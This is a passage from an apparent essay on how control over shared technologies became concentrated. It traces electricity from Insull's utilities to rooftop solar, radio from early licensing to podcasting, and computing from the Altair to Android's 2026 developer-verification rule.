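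A commission reviewed the utility's prices, and the utility usually got protection from competitors in return. This arrangement probably wasn't the original cause of re-concentration in Chicago, because Insull had his virtual monopoly by about 1902 and Illinois had no state utility commission until 1914. Regulation did make the monopoly harder to dislodge. The argument against duplication was strong for wires, because two sets in one street would double the cost, but weaker for generation, because several power stations can feed the same wires.

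Britain shows that rules could affect the number of companies. Parliament tied suppliers to local boundaries, and London still had about 65 of them on the eve of the First World War, using ten different frequencies. Such rules delayed large systems but did not remove the advantage of sharing, and in 1926 Parliament created a national board to connect the best stations.

The rules also limited what an American private plant could do with its spare capacity. A factory could generate for itself, but if it ran a line across the street and sold power to its neighbours, it risked becoming a utility and needing a franchise. So it could not easily raise its load factor the way Insull had. Bluestein and Lihn's *Historical Impacts and Future Trends in Industrial Cogeneration* describes how, by the 1970s, many utilities also refused to buy a factory's surplus, charged heavily for backup power and set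 prohibitive conditions for connection.

Congress removed much of this in 1978. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act made utilities buy power from qualifying plants at what it would have cost the utilities to generate it themselves, and sell those plants backup power at reasonable rates. The capacity of industrial plants that generate both electricity and useful heat grew from about 10 gigawatts in 1981 to nearly 46 in 1996. Two thirds of the growth came from plants designed mainly to sell to utilities, so the law did more to spread the ownership of generation than to revive private factory plants.

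### What users gained and gave up

The price of electricity fell from about 24 cents a kilowatt-hour for Pearl Street's first customers to 5.6 cents for the average American household in 1932. The share of homes using electricity rose from 8 percent in 1907 to 67 percent in 1932. Few of those households could have afforded their own engine and someone to tend it. Average prices fell partly because generation became cheaper and partly because utilities sold a growing share of their output to industry at low rates.

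Large users got the best prices, partly because they could threaten to generate their own power. In 1937, by Gould's figures, big commercial and industrial customers paid 1.14 cents a kilowatt-hour and households in towns paid 4.32 cents. Some of the gap reflects the cost of delivering small amounts at low voltage in the evening, when demand was highest. The rest probably reflects bargaining power, though these averages alone don't separate the two.

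Users who stopped generating their own power also gave up a say in who got it and on what terms. Over 80 percent of urban homes had electricity in 1932, but only 11 percent of farm homes did, largely because companies saw little profit in running long lines to scattered customers. Federal loans to rural cooperatives then financed much of the expansion to farms, and almost 80 percent of farms had power by 1950.

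Ownership became far more concentrated than sharing power stations required. By the late 1920s, 16 holding companies, which owned controlling stakes in many utilities, controlled more than 75 percent of US generation. Insull's group produced one-eighth of the nation's power in 1931, according to the Corporation for National Research Initiatives, and its collapse affected more than a million investors. In 1935 Congress put the holding companies under federal regulation. Large systems were usually more reliable than a single basement engine, but a failure could spread through them. In November 1965, one faulty relay setting started a blackout that reached about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada.

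### Rooftop solar

Solar panels have returned some generation to users' premises, in Australia more than in almost any other country. By the end of 2025 more than four million Australian homes and small businesses had rooftop panels, about one household in three. The panels supplied roughly an eighth of the country's electricity. In July 2025 the federal government began subsidizing home batteries, cutting the price by about 30 percent, and buyers installed well over 100,000 in the first six months.

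Solar panels suit a house better than a steam engine did because they need no fuel or attendant, and a small set works about as efficiently as a large one. A solar farm still produces electricity more cheaply, but a household compares the cost of electricity from its panels with the retail price, which includes the cost of the wires. It might save 30 cents on each kilowatt-hour it uses from its own roof but earn only a few cents on each one it exports.

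A battery lets a home with solar panels use more of its midday surplus after dark, but very few such homes have left the grid. Suppose a household uses 16 kilowatt-hours a day, 10 of them at night. A 10-kilowatt-hour battery covers an ordinary night. In a dull winter week, when the panels produce only 6 kilowatt-hours a day, the house falls 10 short each day. Getting through five such days would take 50 kilowatt-hours of storage, or five batteries, four of which would sit almost idle for the rest of the year. The same low load factor made basement plants expensive. A grid connection supplies the missing power more cheaply because it links the house to distant generators and to other customers whose needs differ.

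A household with rooftop solar owns its panels but still depends on the shared grid, whose operators can set conditions. Since September 2020, South Australia has required new rooftop systems to allow remote disconnection, so that operators can keep the grid stable when panels produce more than it can absorb. Operators first disconnected systems this way in March 2021, on a mild, sunny Sunday when demand was low.

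## Radio broadcasting in the United States and Britain

A factory that bought power from a utility could still start up its own generators, but an American broadcaster who lost a frequency had no such fallback, because transmitting without a licence was illegal. In the mid-1920s colleges, churches, newspapers and department stores ran hundreds of radio stations in the United States. By 1931 two networks accounted for nearly 70 percent of American broadcasting. Britain had a single broadcaster almost from the start.

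### From amateurs to broadcasters

Before 1920 radio mostly carried Morse code from one operator to another, and many operators were amateurs with home-made equipment. The US Radio Act of 1912 required anyone who transmitted to hold a federal licence and confined amateurs to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which engineers then thought nearly worthless. The licences were free, and none gave its holder exclusive use of a frequency.

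When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the government ordered amateurs to take down their stations, and the navy took over most commercial ones. The navy wanted to keep control after the war, but Congress refused, and amateurs began transmitting again in late 1919. During the war the armed forces had trained thousands of radio operators, so more people understood the technology after the shutdown than before it.

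Broadcasting to the public took off after KDKA in Pittsburgh began broadcasting with presidential election results on November 2, 1920. Westinghouse had set up the station to help sell receivers. Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, reports 3 stations in September 1921, 28 that December and 576 a year later. Owners included flour mills, vaudeville theatres, cabarets and the YMCA. McChesney (1991), in *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy*, counts well over 200 non-profit stations in 1925, about two fifths of the total. Most companies with stations ran them for publicity and did not expect broadcasting itself to make money.

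Amateurs had little part in this boom. In January 1922 the Commerce Department barred them from broadcasting music, news or speeches to the public, though they could still talk to one another. The Federal Radio Commission (1933) counted 41,555 amateur stations and 599 broadcasting stations in June 1933. Two-way radio therefore stayed in many hands, but relatively few people had the right to address a mass audience.

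### Why stations interfered with one another

Each station sends out a steady carrier wave at its own frequency and adds the sound to it. When two carriers reach the same receiver, they produce a tone whose pitch is the difference between their frequencies. Stations at 1,000 and 1,001 kilocycles (now called kilohertz) would produce a whistle of 1,000 cycles per second, which listeners would find hard to ignore. A gap of 10 kilocycles raises the tone to 10,000 cycles, too high for most receivers of the time to reproduce.

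Stations sharing a frequency could still interfere with each other because their transmitters drifted. In 1927 regulators allowed each station to stray by half a kilocycle. If one strayed up by that much and the other down, they produced the same 1,000-cycle whistle. At night these signals reflect off the upper atmosphere and travel hundreds of miles, so a station too faint to understand could still spoil reception of another. People near either transmitter might notice nothing, while farmers between the two heard mostly whistling.

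In cities, ordinary receivers could not separate strong local signals unless they were about 50 kilocycles apart. The broadcasting band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, which left room for at most 20 stations in one city at a time, but Chicago had more than 40.

### The government loses its licensing power

The Commerce Department at first put nearly all broadcasters on one frequency, so hundreds of stations had to take turns. In 1923 it opened about 70 channels and gave clearer ones to large companies such as the telephone monopoly AT&T and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). A federal court ruled the same year that the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, could choose a station's frequency and hours but could not refuse it a licence. Hoover still refused new applicants once the channels filled up.

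Newcomers then had to buy an existing station, and the department let the buyer keep its frequency. Who could broadcast therefore depended on money before Congress had passed any law designed for broadcasting. The Chicago Tribune bought a station for $50,000 in 1924. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free licence instead, and in January 1926 the department replied that every frequency was taken. Morris Ernst of the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that buying one would have cost the federation $250,000. Later that year RCA paid AT&T $1 million for the New York station WEAF, including $800,000 for the frequency.

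In April 1926 another federal court ruled, in a case against the Zenith Radio Corporation, that Hoover could not assign frequencies or hours either. The acting attorney general agreed in July, and Hoover did not appeal. About 200 new stations went on the air, and many existing ones moved to better frequencies or raised their power. The Federal Radio Commission (1927) found 732 stations on 89 wavelengths when it began work in March 1927. Of these, 129 operated between the authorized channels, where each interfered with the channels on both sides as well as its own frequency.

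Congress had created the commission in the Radio Act of February 23, 1927. The five commissioners could grant a licence if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", but a licence did not give its holder ownership of the frequency.

### General Order 40

The commission's first reallocation, in June 1927, spread out the frequencies of stations in big cities. Rural listeners still heard whistling, and many people complained. The number of stations sharing each frequency at night had to fall, so some stations had to lose hours, power or their place on the dial.

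General Order 40, which the commission issued on August 30, 1928, and put into effect that November, reassigned nearly every station in the country. It kept 96 channels, reserved six for Canada and divided the other 90 into classes. Forty became clear channels, each used at night by only one station, with up to 50,000 watts. Congress had just required the commission to treat the country's five geographical zones equally, and Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928) lists eight clear channels for each. Most of the other channels were regional, each shared by several stations far from one another, and six were local channels for weak stations fairly close together.

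Clear channels made technical sense, because a station with no rival on its frequency could reach farmers hundreds of miles away without interference. But a 50,000-watt assignment was useful only to an owner who could pay for the transmitter, and the licensing procedure favoured the same owners. Licences lasted three months, and anyone could then challenge a station for its frequency. The commission rarely had to refuse a licence outright. It compared the rivals' equipment, finances and past service, and usually gave the better-equipped one most of the hours. A college station left with a few daytime hours lost listeners and found it harder to raise money, which weakened its case at the next hearing.

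The commission also argued that commercial stations deserved priority. In its 1929 report, it called them "general public service" broadcasters because they had to please a wide audience to attract advertisers. It called educational, religious and labour stations "propaganda" stations, a term it said it did not mean as an insult, and advised them to ask commercial stations for airtime.

The commission treated networks more gently. In September 1928 it ordered clear-channel stations within 300 miles of each other not to carry the same programme for more than an hour each evening. But it postponed the rule five times and repealed it in December 1929, before it had ever taken effect.

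RCA formed the National Broadcasting Company (NBC) in 1926, and the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) followed in 1927. Both networks supplied programmes to affiliated stations over telephone lines. They grew over almost exactly the same period in which non-profit stations declined.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Educational stations (Hazlett) | 98 in 1927 | 43 in 1933 |
| All non-profit stations (McChesney) | About 200 in 1927 | Under a third as many in 1933 |
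| NBC and CBS affiliates as a share of all stations (McChesney) | 6.4% in 1927 | 30% in 1931 |

Of the 40 clear-channel stations, 37 either belonged to a network or carried its programmes as affiliates. McChesney's figure of nearly 70 percent for the networks' share of broadcasting in 1931 accounts for stations' power and hours as well as their number. It probably includes affiliates' local programmes, which would overstate how much the networks controlled. The figure for non-profit stations, 2 percent of broadcast time in 1934, is less uncertain.

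### What scarcity, cost, advertising and law each did

With more than eight stations per wavelength, some had to leave the air or share, but the size of the band was partly a choice. In 1925 an industry conference voted down a plan to extend it to 2,000 kilocycles, which would have increased the number of channels by about half. The new commission also declined to widen the band in April 1927, citing inconvenience to listeners, whose receivers could not tune to the new frequencies. Hazlett replies that these listeners could have kept hearing the old stations on their old receivers, while anyone who wanted more stations could have bought a new one. A wider band would also have exposed established broadcasters to more competition.

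Transmitters were harder to afford for colleges than for companies that could count a station as advertising. Colleges and universities had obtained 151 licences by the end of 1924, but only 98 educational stations remained in 1927, before General Order 40. Lack of money probably explains much of that early decline, although Hoover's 1923 plan had already given many non-profit stations poor frequencies.

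Networks could spread the cost of a program over many stations. If a variety show cost $10,000 and each station reached 50,000 listeners, a station producing the show alone would pay 20 cents per listener. Fifty stations sharing it would pay 0.4 cents per listener, plus the hire of the telephone lines. A national advertiser could also reach the whole audience through a single contract. Radio advertising, which had barely existed on a national scale before 1928, reached $72 million a year by 1934. Cost sharing and national advertising did not depend on the commission, and they would probably have produced large networks under almost any rules.

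Law explains better than economies of scale why so little remained for anyone else. Most of the networks' rise came after General Order 40, which gave their affiliates the best frequencies. The later history of FM supports this explanation. In 1945 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had replaced the radio commission in 1934, reserved 20 of the 100 FM channels for non-commercial educational stations. Public and college stations still occupy those channels, even though they compete with commercial networks that have the same economies of scale.

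### Was the outcome still open?

McChesney argues that commercial broadcasters could have lost the contest over American radio. Before 1927 hardly anyone expected networks and advertising to dominate, and on-air advertising was unpopular. Three commissioners with close ties to the industry worked out General Order 40 in unpublicized meetings with broadcasters and engineers. Educators, labour unions, religious groups and civil libertarians then formed an opposition. One bill would have reserved 15 percent of channels for non-profit stations. The strongest proposal, the Wagner-Hatfield amendment, would have reserved 25 percent, but the Senate rejected it 42 to 23 in May 1934. The Communications Act became law the following month.

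The economist Thomas Hazlett thinks there was another alternative in 1926, which was for courts to protect stations that had used a frequency first. That autumn a small Chicago station moved to within 40 kilocycles of WGN, the Chicago Tribune's station, and the Tribune sued. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, Judge Francis Wilson ordered the small station to stay at least 50 kilocycles away until a final hearing. He reasoned that WGN had acquired a right to its frequency by building a business on it, much as a shop acquires a right to the name its customers know. *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (Radio Broadcast, 1927) reported that various court decisions were upholding such priority rights.

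In December 1926, within weeks of the ruling, Congress passed a resolution requiring broadcasters to sign away any claim to own a frequency. Hazlett concludes that Congress wanted control over who broadcast and that interference gave it an opportunity to take that control. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the bill behind the 1927 act, said at the time that "chaos in the air will be righted as a matter of business." In Hazlett's account, existing stations received free frequencies and protection from new competitors, and politicians gained influence over a powerful medium.

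The evidence supports Hazlett on several points. Officials and broadcasters understood frequency rights well enough to buy and sell them, and the commission largely returned stations to their earlier assignments. But *Oak Leaves* was one temporary order from a county court, about two stations in the same area, and Hazlett concedes that it could not settle the national question. An Iowa college suffering interference from a station in Ohio would have faced a much harder case. The commission issued General Order 40 to deal with whistling across state lines.

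Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, challenge Hazlett's account of the motives. In the congressional debates, speakers repeatedly warned that whoever bought up the limited number of stations could control public opinion. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas pointed out that if a trust bought every newspaper, competitors could start new ones, but if it bought every station, nobody could start another. Moss and Fein also note that the act barred foreigners from owning stations. This reduced the number of possible buyers, so incumbents seeking the highest price for their stations had no reason to want the rule. The speeches may have hidden other motives, but the evidence that they were sincere is fairly good.

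Radio became highly concentrated under the commission Congress had created, even if Congress had feared concentration. Hazlett (2014) points out that lawmakers re-enacted the 1927 law in 1934, after watching it work for seven years. That makes it hard to treat the concentration as an accident. It does not show that they had intended it in 1927, because by 1934 they faced a rich industry lobbying to keep its position.

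I find McChesney more persuasive about who lost under licensing, and Hazlett about why established stations accepted it. The evidence supports McChesney's view that the outcome was still open more strongly for 1927 and 1928 than for 1934, when the reformers lost by 19 votes. Property rights might have served early college stations better, because the stations could have sold their frequencies instead of losing them without payment. But the Chicago prices suggest that companies would have bought them, so ownership might well have narrowed anyway.

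### Britain starts with one broadcaster

Britain had amateur experimenters too, but a 1904 law already required a Post Office licence to transmit or even to receive. In 1922 the Post Office had many applications to broadcast. Its officials had watched American stations interfere with one another and did not want to choose among the applicants, so they pressed the leading radio manufacturers to form one company. The British Broadcasting Company began daily broadcasts in November 1922. The manufacturers wanted programmes on the air to help sell receivers. Listeners paid ten shillings a year for a receiving licence, half of which went to the company.

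On January 1, 1927, less than two months before the American Radio Act, a public corporation with a royal charter, today's BBC, replaced the company. Unlike the United States, Britain did not have many colleges and churches with stations to lose. The number of listening licences grew from about two million at the end of 1926 to about nine million in 1939, while the right to broadcast stayed with one organization. Frequencies were similarly scarce in both countries, so scarcity does not explain why Britain ended up with a public monopoly and the United States with commercial networks.

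The government could easily pressure a single broadcaster. During the General Strike of 1926 it considered taking over the BBC but did not. Even so, the BBC kept the Labour leader Ramsay MacDonald off the air and delayed an appeal for compromise by the Archbishop of Canterbury.

Current's *Tuning out education, Chapter 2* describes American broadcasters' recurrent fear that anger at advertising, together with the BBC's example, would lead to a government network or outright nationalization. They responded in part by offering educators free airtime as a substitute for having their own stations. British listeners who wanted an alternative to the BBC tuned in to commercial stations abroad, and later to pirate stations on ships. Legal commercial radio on land began in Britain only in 1973.

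### Ownership after 1996 and low-power FM

Television took much of the American radio networks' audience and advertising in the 1950s, and stations returned to recorded music and local programmes. Until 1996 federal rules limited a company to owning 20 AM and 20 FM stations nationwide. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed the national limit and let one company own up to eight stations in the largest local markets.

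Within about six years the number of owners fell by roughly a third, although the number of stations rose slightly. Clear Channel grew from about 40 stations to about 1,200. Because the technology hardly changed in those years, this is the clearest evidence in radio's history that a legal limit had been holding back concentration of ownership. Despite its size, the company, by then called iHeartMedia and heavily in debt, filed for bankruptcy in 2018.

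In 2000 the FCC created a licence for non-commercial FM stations of up to 100 watts, which reach a few miles. Established broadcasters, including National Public Radio, warned of interference, and Congress soon made most city frequencies off limits. A study Congress had ordered found little risk, and in 2011 a new law relaxed the restriction. About 2,000 of these stations now broadcast. They gave churches, schools and local groups a way back into broadcasting, though their audiences are tiny compared with those of the commercial chains.

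### Podcasting

A podcast needs no frequency or licence. Its maker puts audio files on a web server with a feed, a public list of episodes that any podcast app can read. Since about 2004, this has let anyone with a microphone publish to a worldwide audience, whereas amateurs in 1922 could not legally broadcast even locally.

Podcast listening has since become concentrated on a few services. Westwood One's *Four months after Netflix's podcast launch* (2026) reports which services weekly podcast listeners in the United States used most in 2019, and YouTube's share in 2026. Net Influencer's *Podcast hosts now twice as influential as social media stars, report finds* gives the 2026 shares for Spotify and Apple from the same survey.

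| Most-used service | July 2019 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 15% | 44% |
| Spotify | 16% | 14% |
| Apple | 29% | 11% |
| All three | 60% | 69% |

The combined share rose modestly, but one service now leads by a wide margin. The squares of the three shares add up to 1,322 for 2019 and 2,253 for 2026, before counting any smaller services. A market with the 2026 score would count as highly concentrated under the US merger guidelines. These are shares of people, not of sales, and the 2026 survey had only 600 respondents.

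Listening time is split more evenly. Edison Research found that YouTube had 32 percent of podcast time in the last quarter of 2025, Spotify 25 percent and Apple 20 percent, a combined 77 percent (PPC Land, *58% of Americans now listen to podcasts monthly, a record*). In another 2026 survey, reported in TV Technology's *S&P Analysis*, Spotify came first, with 45 percent of listeners using it and 39 percent using YouTube Music, but respondents could evidently name more than one service. In Britain, Ofcom's *Top trends from our latest audio listening research* (2026) lists YouTube and Spotify ahead of the BBC's app among online audio services of all kinds.

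Video accounts for some of YouTube's gain. The share of weekly podcast consumers who prefer to actively watch podcasts rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 49 percent in 2026, according to Westwood One. Video files are far larger than audio files and cost more to store and deliver, so most podcasters leave hosting to a platform. YouTube then decides what to recommend, which advertisements to allow and whether a channel stays up.

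Audio feeds give podcasters more freedom than YouTube does. A podcaster who changes hosting companies can redirect the old feed to a new address, and subscribers' apps will follow it, but YouTube subscribers cannot be moved that way. Radio Ink's *YouTube's Podcasting Rise Shifts Habits, But Not Audio Loyalty* reports that Apple's app, which reads the open feeds, still dominates downloads even though far more people name YouTube as their main service. Many podcasters publish in both places, so they would lose only part of their audience if they lost their YouTube channel, whereas a broadcaster who lost a licence in 1928 lost all of it.

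## Personal computers and phones

Unlike American broadcasters, who needed the state's permission to transmit, people needed no licence to own or program a computer, but until the 1970s hardly anyone could afford one. Over the next decade millions of people got computers of their own, and they have kept them. Control became concentrated in the operating system, the software that every other program depends on, first on the desktop and then, more tightly, on phones.

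### From mainframes to machines people owned

In the 1960s most computers were mainframes, room-sized machines that companies and universities often rented from IBM, which had most of the market. Users handed in programs on punched cards and collected the printouts later, or typed at a terminal connected to a shared machine. Whoever managed the machine decided which programs ran and when.

The microprocessor, which put the central circuits on a single chip, made far cheaper computers possible. In January 1975 the magazine *Popular Electronics* put the Altair 8800 on its cover. A small New Mexico company, MITS, sold it as a kit for about $400. It had 256 bytes of memory and no keyboard or screen, so owners entered programs by flipping switches. MITS had hoped to sell a few hundred but received thousands of orders. Hobbyists formed clubs to trade circuit designs and software, including copies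 of Microsoft's first product, a version of the BASIC programming language for the Altair. In February 1976 Bill Gates published an open letter complaining that most of its users had not paid for it.

The Apple II of 1977 came assembled, with a keyboard and eight slots into which owners could plug circuit boards from any maker. In 1979 VisiCalc, the first personal computer spreadsheet, gave small businesses a reason to buy an Apple II. VisiCalc's developers did not need Apple's permission to sell it.

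IBM followed in August 1981 with a machine that cost $1,565 in its basic form. To finish it quickly, IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. It also published the technical details so that other firms could make accessories. IBM's main protection against copies was the copyright on the BIOS, a small program that connected the hardware to the operating system. Compaq had one group of engineers describe what the BIOS did, and a second group, who had never seen IBM's code, write a program that did the same. Compaq's compatible computer went on sale in early 1983, and other firms soon sold substitute BIOS chips to any manufacturer. Microsoft had kept the right to license its operating system to these clone makers.

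IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a new line of computers whose internal connections it had patented. Rivals kept building on the old design and agreed on their own successor, and most buyers stayed with them. IBM sold its personal computer business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

By the late 1980s many companies made personal computers, and anyone could learn how they worked from manuals and magazines. Owners could install any program, and programmers could sell to any owner, without needing permission. The computers needed almost no shared infrastructure except the electricity grid. Ahn has this history in mind when forecasting that AI will move onto people's own devices. But nearly all the clones of the IBM PC used processors designed by Intel and ran Microsoft's operating system.

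### How control settled on the operating system

A program written for one operating system usually will not run on another until its developer adapts it. Suppose that adapting a program costs $200,000, that each copy earns $50, and that one user in a thousand buys it. On a system with 95 million users, the developer sells 95,000 copies and earns $4.75 million. On a system with 3 million users, the developer sells 3,000 copies and earns $150,000, which is less than the cost of adapting the program. The developer therefore does not adapt it for the smaller system, and the next buyer has another reason to choose the larger one. Klemperer describes this as an indirect network effect.

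The US District Court for the District of Columbia's 1999 *Findings of Fact* in the antitrust case *United States v. Microsoft* called this the "applications barrier to entry". Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible personal computers had exceeded 90 percent in every year of the previous decade, and had been at least 95 percent for the last couple of years. Even with Apple's computers included, its share was well above 80 percent. A 95 percent share alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of over 9,000. The market for the computers themselves is much less concentrated. The five largest makers today, led by Lenovo with about a quarter of sales, together contribute roughly 1,400 points.

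IBM tried to overcome the barrier in late 1994, when it introduced OS/2 Warp and spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers. At its peak the system had about 2,500 applications and 10 percent of the market, and IBM stopped trying to attract developers in 1996. Apple's system had more than 12,000 applications and still could not threaten Windows, which had over 70,000.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputed the idea that the 70,000 programs available for Windows protected Microsoft from competition. A newcomer does seem to need fewer than that, since most people use only a handful. But IBM's OS/2 and Apple's system each had thousands of programs and still failed to win many customers from Windows. Apple's prices were also well above average, so its failure is weaker evidence of that protection than IBM's.

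Compaq had broken IBM's hold on the hardware by copying the BIOS, which was small and changed little, so a copy stayed useful. IBM tried something similar with Windows but failed, because Windows offered programmers thousands of functions and Microsoft kept adding more.

Microsoft's contracts also kept rivals out. In the early 1990s the company charged many manufacturers for every computer they shipped, including those without its software. A manufacturer that installed a rival system therefore paid for two systems. Microsoft agreed to stop this in a 1994 settlement with the US government.

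### United States v. Microsoft

The government sued Microsoft in 1998 over its response to the web browser. Netscape's Navigator, which appeared in December 1994, ran on many operating systems and offered functions that programmers could build on. If developers wrote enough programs for the browser, users would no longer care which operating system they had. Microsoft gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, built it into Windows, restricted manufacturers from removing it and made deals with internet providers to promote it.

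Jackson held in his April 2000 conclusions of law (reproduced by PBS) that Microsoft's market share and the barrier together created a presumption of monopoly power. That June he ordered Microsoft to split into an operating-system company and an applications company. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but it threw out the break-up and removed Jackson from the case because he had talked to reporters about it.

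The government then settled. Microsoft had to disclose the Windows functions that its own browser and similar programs used, offer the largest computer manufacturers uniform licence terms, and let them hide Internet Explorer's icons and promote rival software. When the settlement expired in 2011, Windows still ran about nine in ten desktop computers.

The case may still have restrained Microsoft from using the same tactics against Google and other web companies, but this is hard to test because nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done without it. The court thought that programs running on web servers might one day weaken the barrier, though not soon. They did weaken it over the following 15 years, as people began handling mail and documents in a browser, which works much the same on any machine. Windows now accounts for around 70 percent of desktop web use.

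### What stayed open on the desktop

Linux, which the Finnish student Linus Torvalds released in 1991, is an operating system that anyone may copy, change and distribute. In 1999 it had between ten and fifteen million users, but most of them ran it on servers, and the court saw no sign that it could overcome the applications barrier. Linux now runs most web servers and all of the 500 fastest supercomputers, and Android is built on its core, but its share of desktops is still only a few percent. A shortage of packaged software matters less on servers because they mostly run a few standard programs or ones their owners wrote.

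Desktop owners can still install almost any program. Windows and Apple's macOS warn users about programs from unknown developers, and Apple has made its warning harder to dismiss, but a determined user can override either one. Software makers can therefore reach desktop customers without paying the company that made the operating system, which limits what Microsoft and Apple can charge in their own desktop stores. Most PCs also let their owners replace Windows with Linux.

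### Phones and Zittrain's warning

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain thought this freedom was fragile. The era of machines that anyone could reprogram began with the Apple II, and he called it an anomaly in his 2009 article *The End of the Generative Internet*. He used "generative" for systems open to contributions their makers had not planned.

Zittrain (2008) set out the argument at length in *The Future of the Internet*. A computer that runs anyone's code will also run a criminal's, most users cannot tell good code from bad, and an infected machine can attack others. As fear spreads, Zittrain argues, users will start to prefer "some form of lockdown" and buy appliances that only the maker can modify. The maker stays connected to the appliance after the sale and can change it at any time, so a government can order the maker to change it. The summary of the book on Zittrain's website gives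 the example of car navigation systems that companies reconfigured, at police demand, to eavesdrop on the people in the car. If most buyers choose such appliances, they lose the openness that produced the useful software.

On the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, Adam Thierer called this "a false choice", because locked and open devices can coexist. He added in a later post there that some people may rationally prefer stability and security.

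Zittrain was largely right about phones. Outside the European Union and a few other places, iPhone owners can get ordinary consumer apps only from Apple's store, and Apple reviews each one. His explanation, that fear of malware would push people toward locked devices, fits less well. Apple locked the iPhone from the start, before phone users had much malware to fear. The first model, released in June 2007, accepted no outside apps except web pages, so the App Store gave its owners more freedom when it opened in July 2008. People seem to have bought the phone because it was pleasant and useful, and accepted the lock along with it. Zittrain has so far been wrong about desktops, which are still open although malware never went away.

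The other reply to Zittrain is that locked devices brought computing to billions of people who had none. About one billion personal computers were in use in 2008, mostly in rich countries and offices. More than four billion people now use smartphones, and many of them have never owned a PC. A village shopkeeper who can now bank and read the news on a phone has gained more capability than a hobbyist lost because devices were locked.

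That is a strong reply to anyone who would have preferred the phones not to exist, but it doesn't show that the lock was necessary. Most of the new users bought phones running Google's Android, which has always allowed sideloading, the installation of apps from outside Google's store. Cheap chips and touchscreens probably helped them more than control over apps did. Zittrain's case for open devices also depended on the PC remaining central enough to compete with appliances, and someone who owns only a phone has no PC to provide that competition.

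### Fees at the app store

A phone maker that controls app installation can charge developers for access. Apple's standard commission is 30 percent of digital sales, or 15 percent for small developers, and Google charged similar fees for years. In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to the iPhone version of its game *Fortnite*. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued.

Epic lost most of the case in 2021. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that it had not proved Apple to be a monopolist, but ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple then allowed developers to link to outside payment pages, but charged a 27 percent fee on purchases made within seven days of following a link, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A developer keeps $7 of a $10 sale made through Apple's system. On the same sale through a link, the developer would pay Apple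 $2.70 and a card processor perhaps another 30 cents or more, leaving $7 at best, and the customer would have to go through extra steps. The judge found that Apple had designed the fee to make the links uneconomic.

In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging anything on these purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but told her to reconsider the commission (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic*, 2025). Apple may recover costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for coordinating the links (The Next Web, *Supreme Court will hear Apple’s appeal over the App Store contempt finding*). In August 2026 Apple proposed a 15 percent commission (Law360, *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*). In November Epic complained that Apple had withheld more than 99 percent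 of the 122,884 documents that matched agreed search terms, according to reports collected by the software developer Michael Tsai in *Apple Granted Stay Over External Purchase Fee* (2026).

The Supreme Court agreed on June 30, 2026 to hear Apple's appeal. The Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) limits the case to whether a judge may punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the conduct in question. The justices could therefore overturn the contempt finding without deciding what fee is fair. According to Engadget's *The Supreme Court will hear an appeal in the long-running case*, a ruling is expected by June 2027, almost seven years after Apple removed *Fortnite*.

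Epic did better against Google than against Apple, although Android is the more open system. A jury found in December 2023 that Google had illegally monopolized Android app distribution, partly through deals with phone makers and developers. Apple makes its own phones and needs no such deals, so Epic had fewer contracts to challenge.

The European Union legislated instead of waiting for courts. Its Digital Markets Act, whose main duties took effect in March 2024, requires the largest platforms to permit outside app stores. Apple opened the iPhone to them in the EU but kept a security check on every app and introduced new charges. Under its first terms, a developer who used an outside store owed 50 euro cents a year for each installation of an app beyond the first million. A developer whose app had three million installations owed €1 million a year, even if the app was free. In April 2025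 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Apple revised its fees again. The rival stores are still small. The law restored the legal right to distribute an app without Apple's store, but Apple could still set terms that made this expensive.

### Android's verification rule

Google has been tightening its control of Android. Since September 30, 2026, certified Android phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have required apps from participating stores to come from developers registered with Google. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the rule will go worldwide from January 2027, starting with seven distributors, including Google's and Samsung's stores, and extending over several months to every source of apps. Certified phones,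 which come with Google's services, make up more than 95 percent of Android devices outside China, according to a count by the open-source app catalogue F-Droid cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

The rule has exceptions. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without showing a government ID or paying a fee. According to the Android Developers Blog (2026), users can still install unregistered apps from a computer with a developer tool, or on the phone through what Google calls the advanced flow. The advanced flow includes a 24-hour wait, according to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). The delay is a sensible defence against a common fraud in which a caller pretends to be from a bank and rushes the victim into installing a malicious app, but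 it also discourages people who simply want an unregistered app.

The campaign site Keep Android Open warns that Google will block unregistered apps on every device "with no opt-out", but users can opt out through the advanced flow. Google says in its defence that registered apps account for over 99 percent of installations. Few users will therefore notice the change at first. It still gives Google more control, because every developer who wants ordinary users must now have an identity on file with the company, which could withdraw the registration or come under government pressure to do so. An author who needs to stay anonymous, for example to help people evade censorship, would have to ask users to go through the slow advanced flow.

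Google gives security as its reason, much as Zittrain predicted. But he expected users to demand the restrictions, whereas Google is imposing them on a system that billions of people chose when it was open.

### Where the computing power sits

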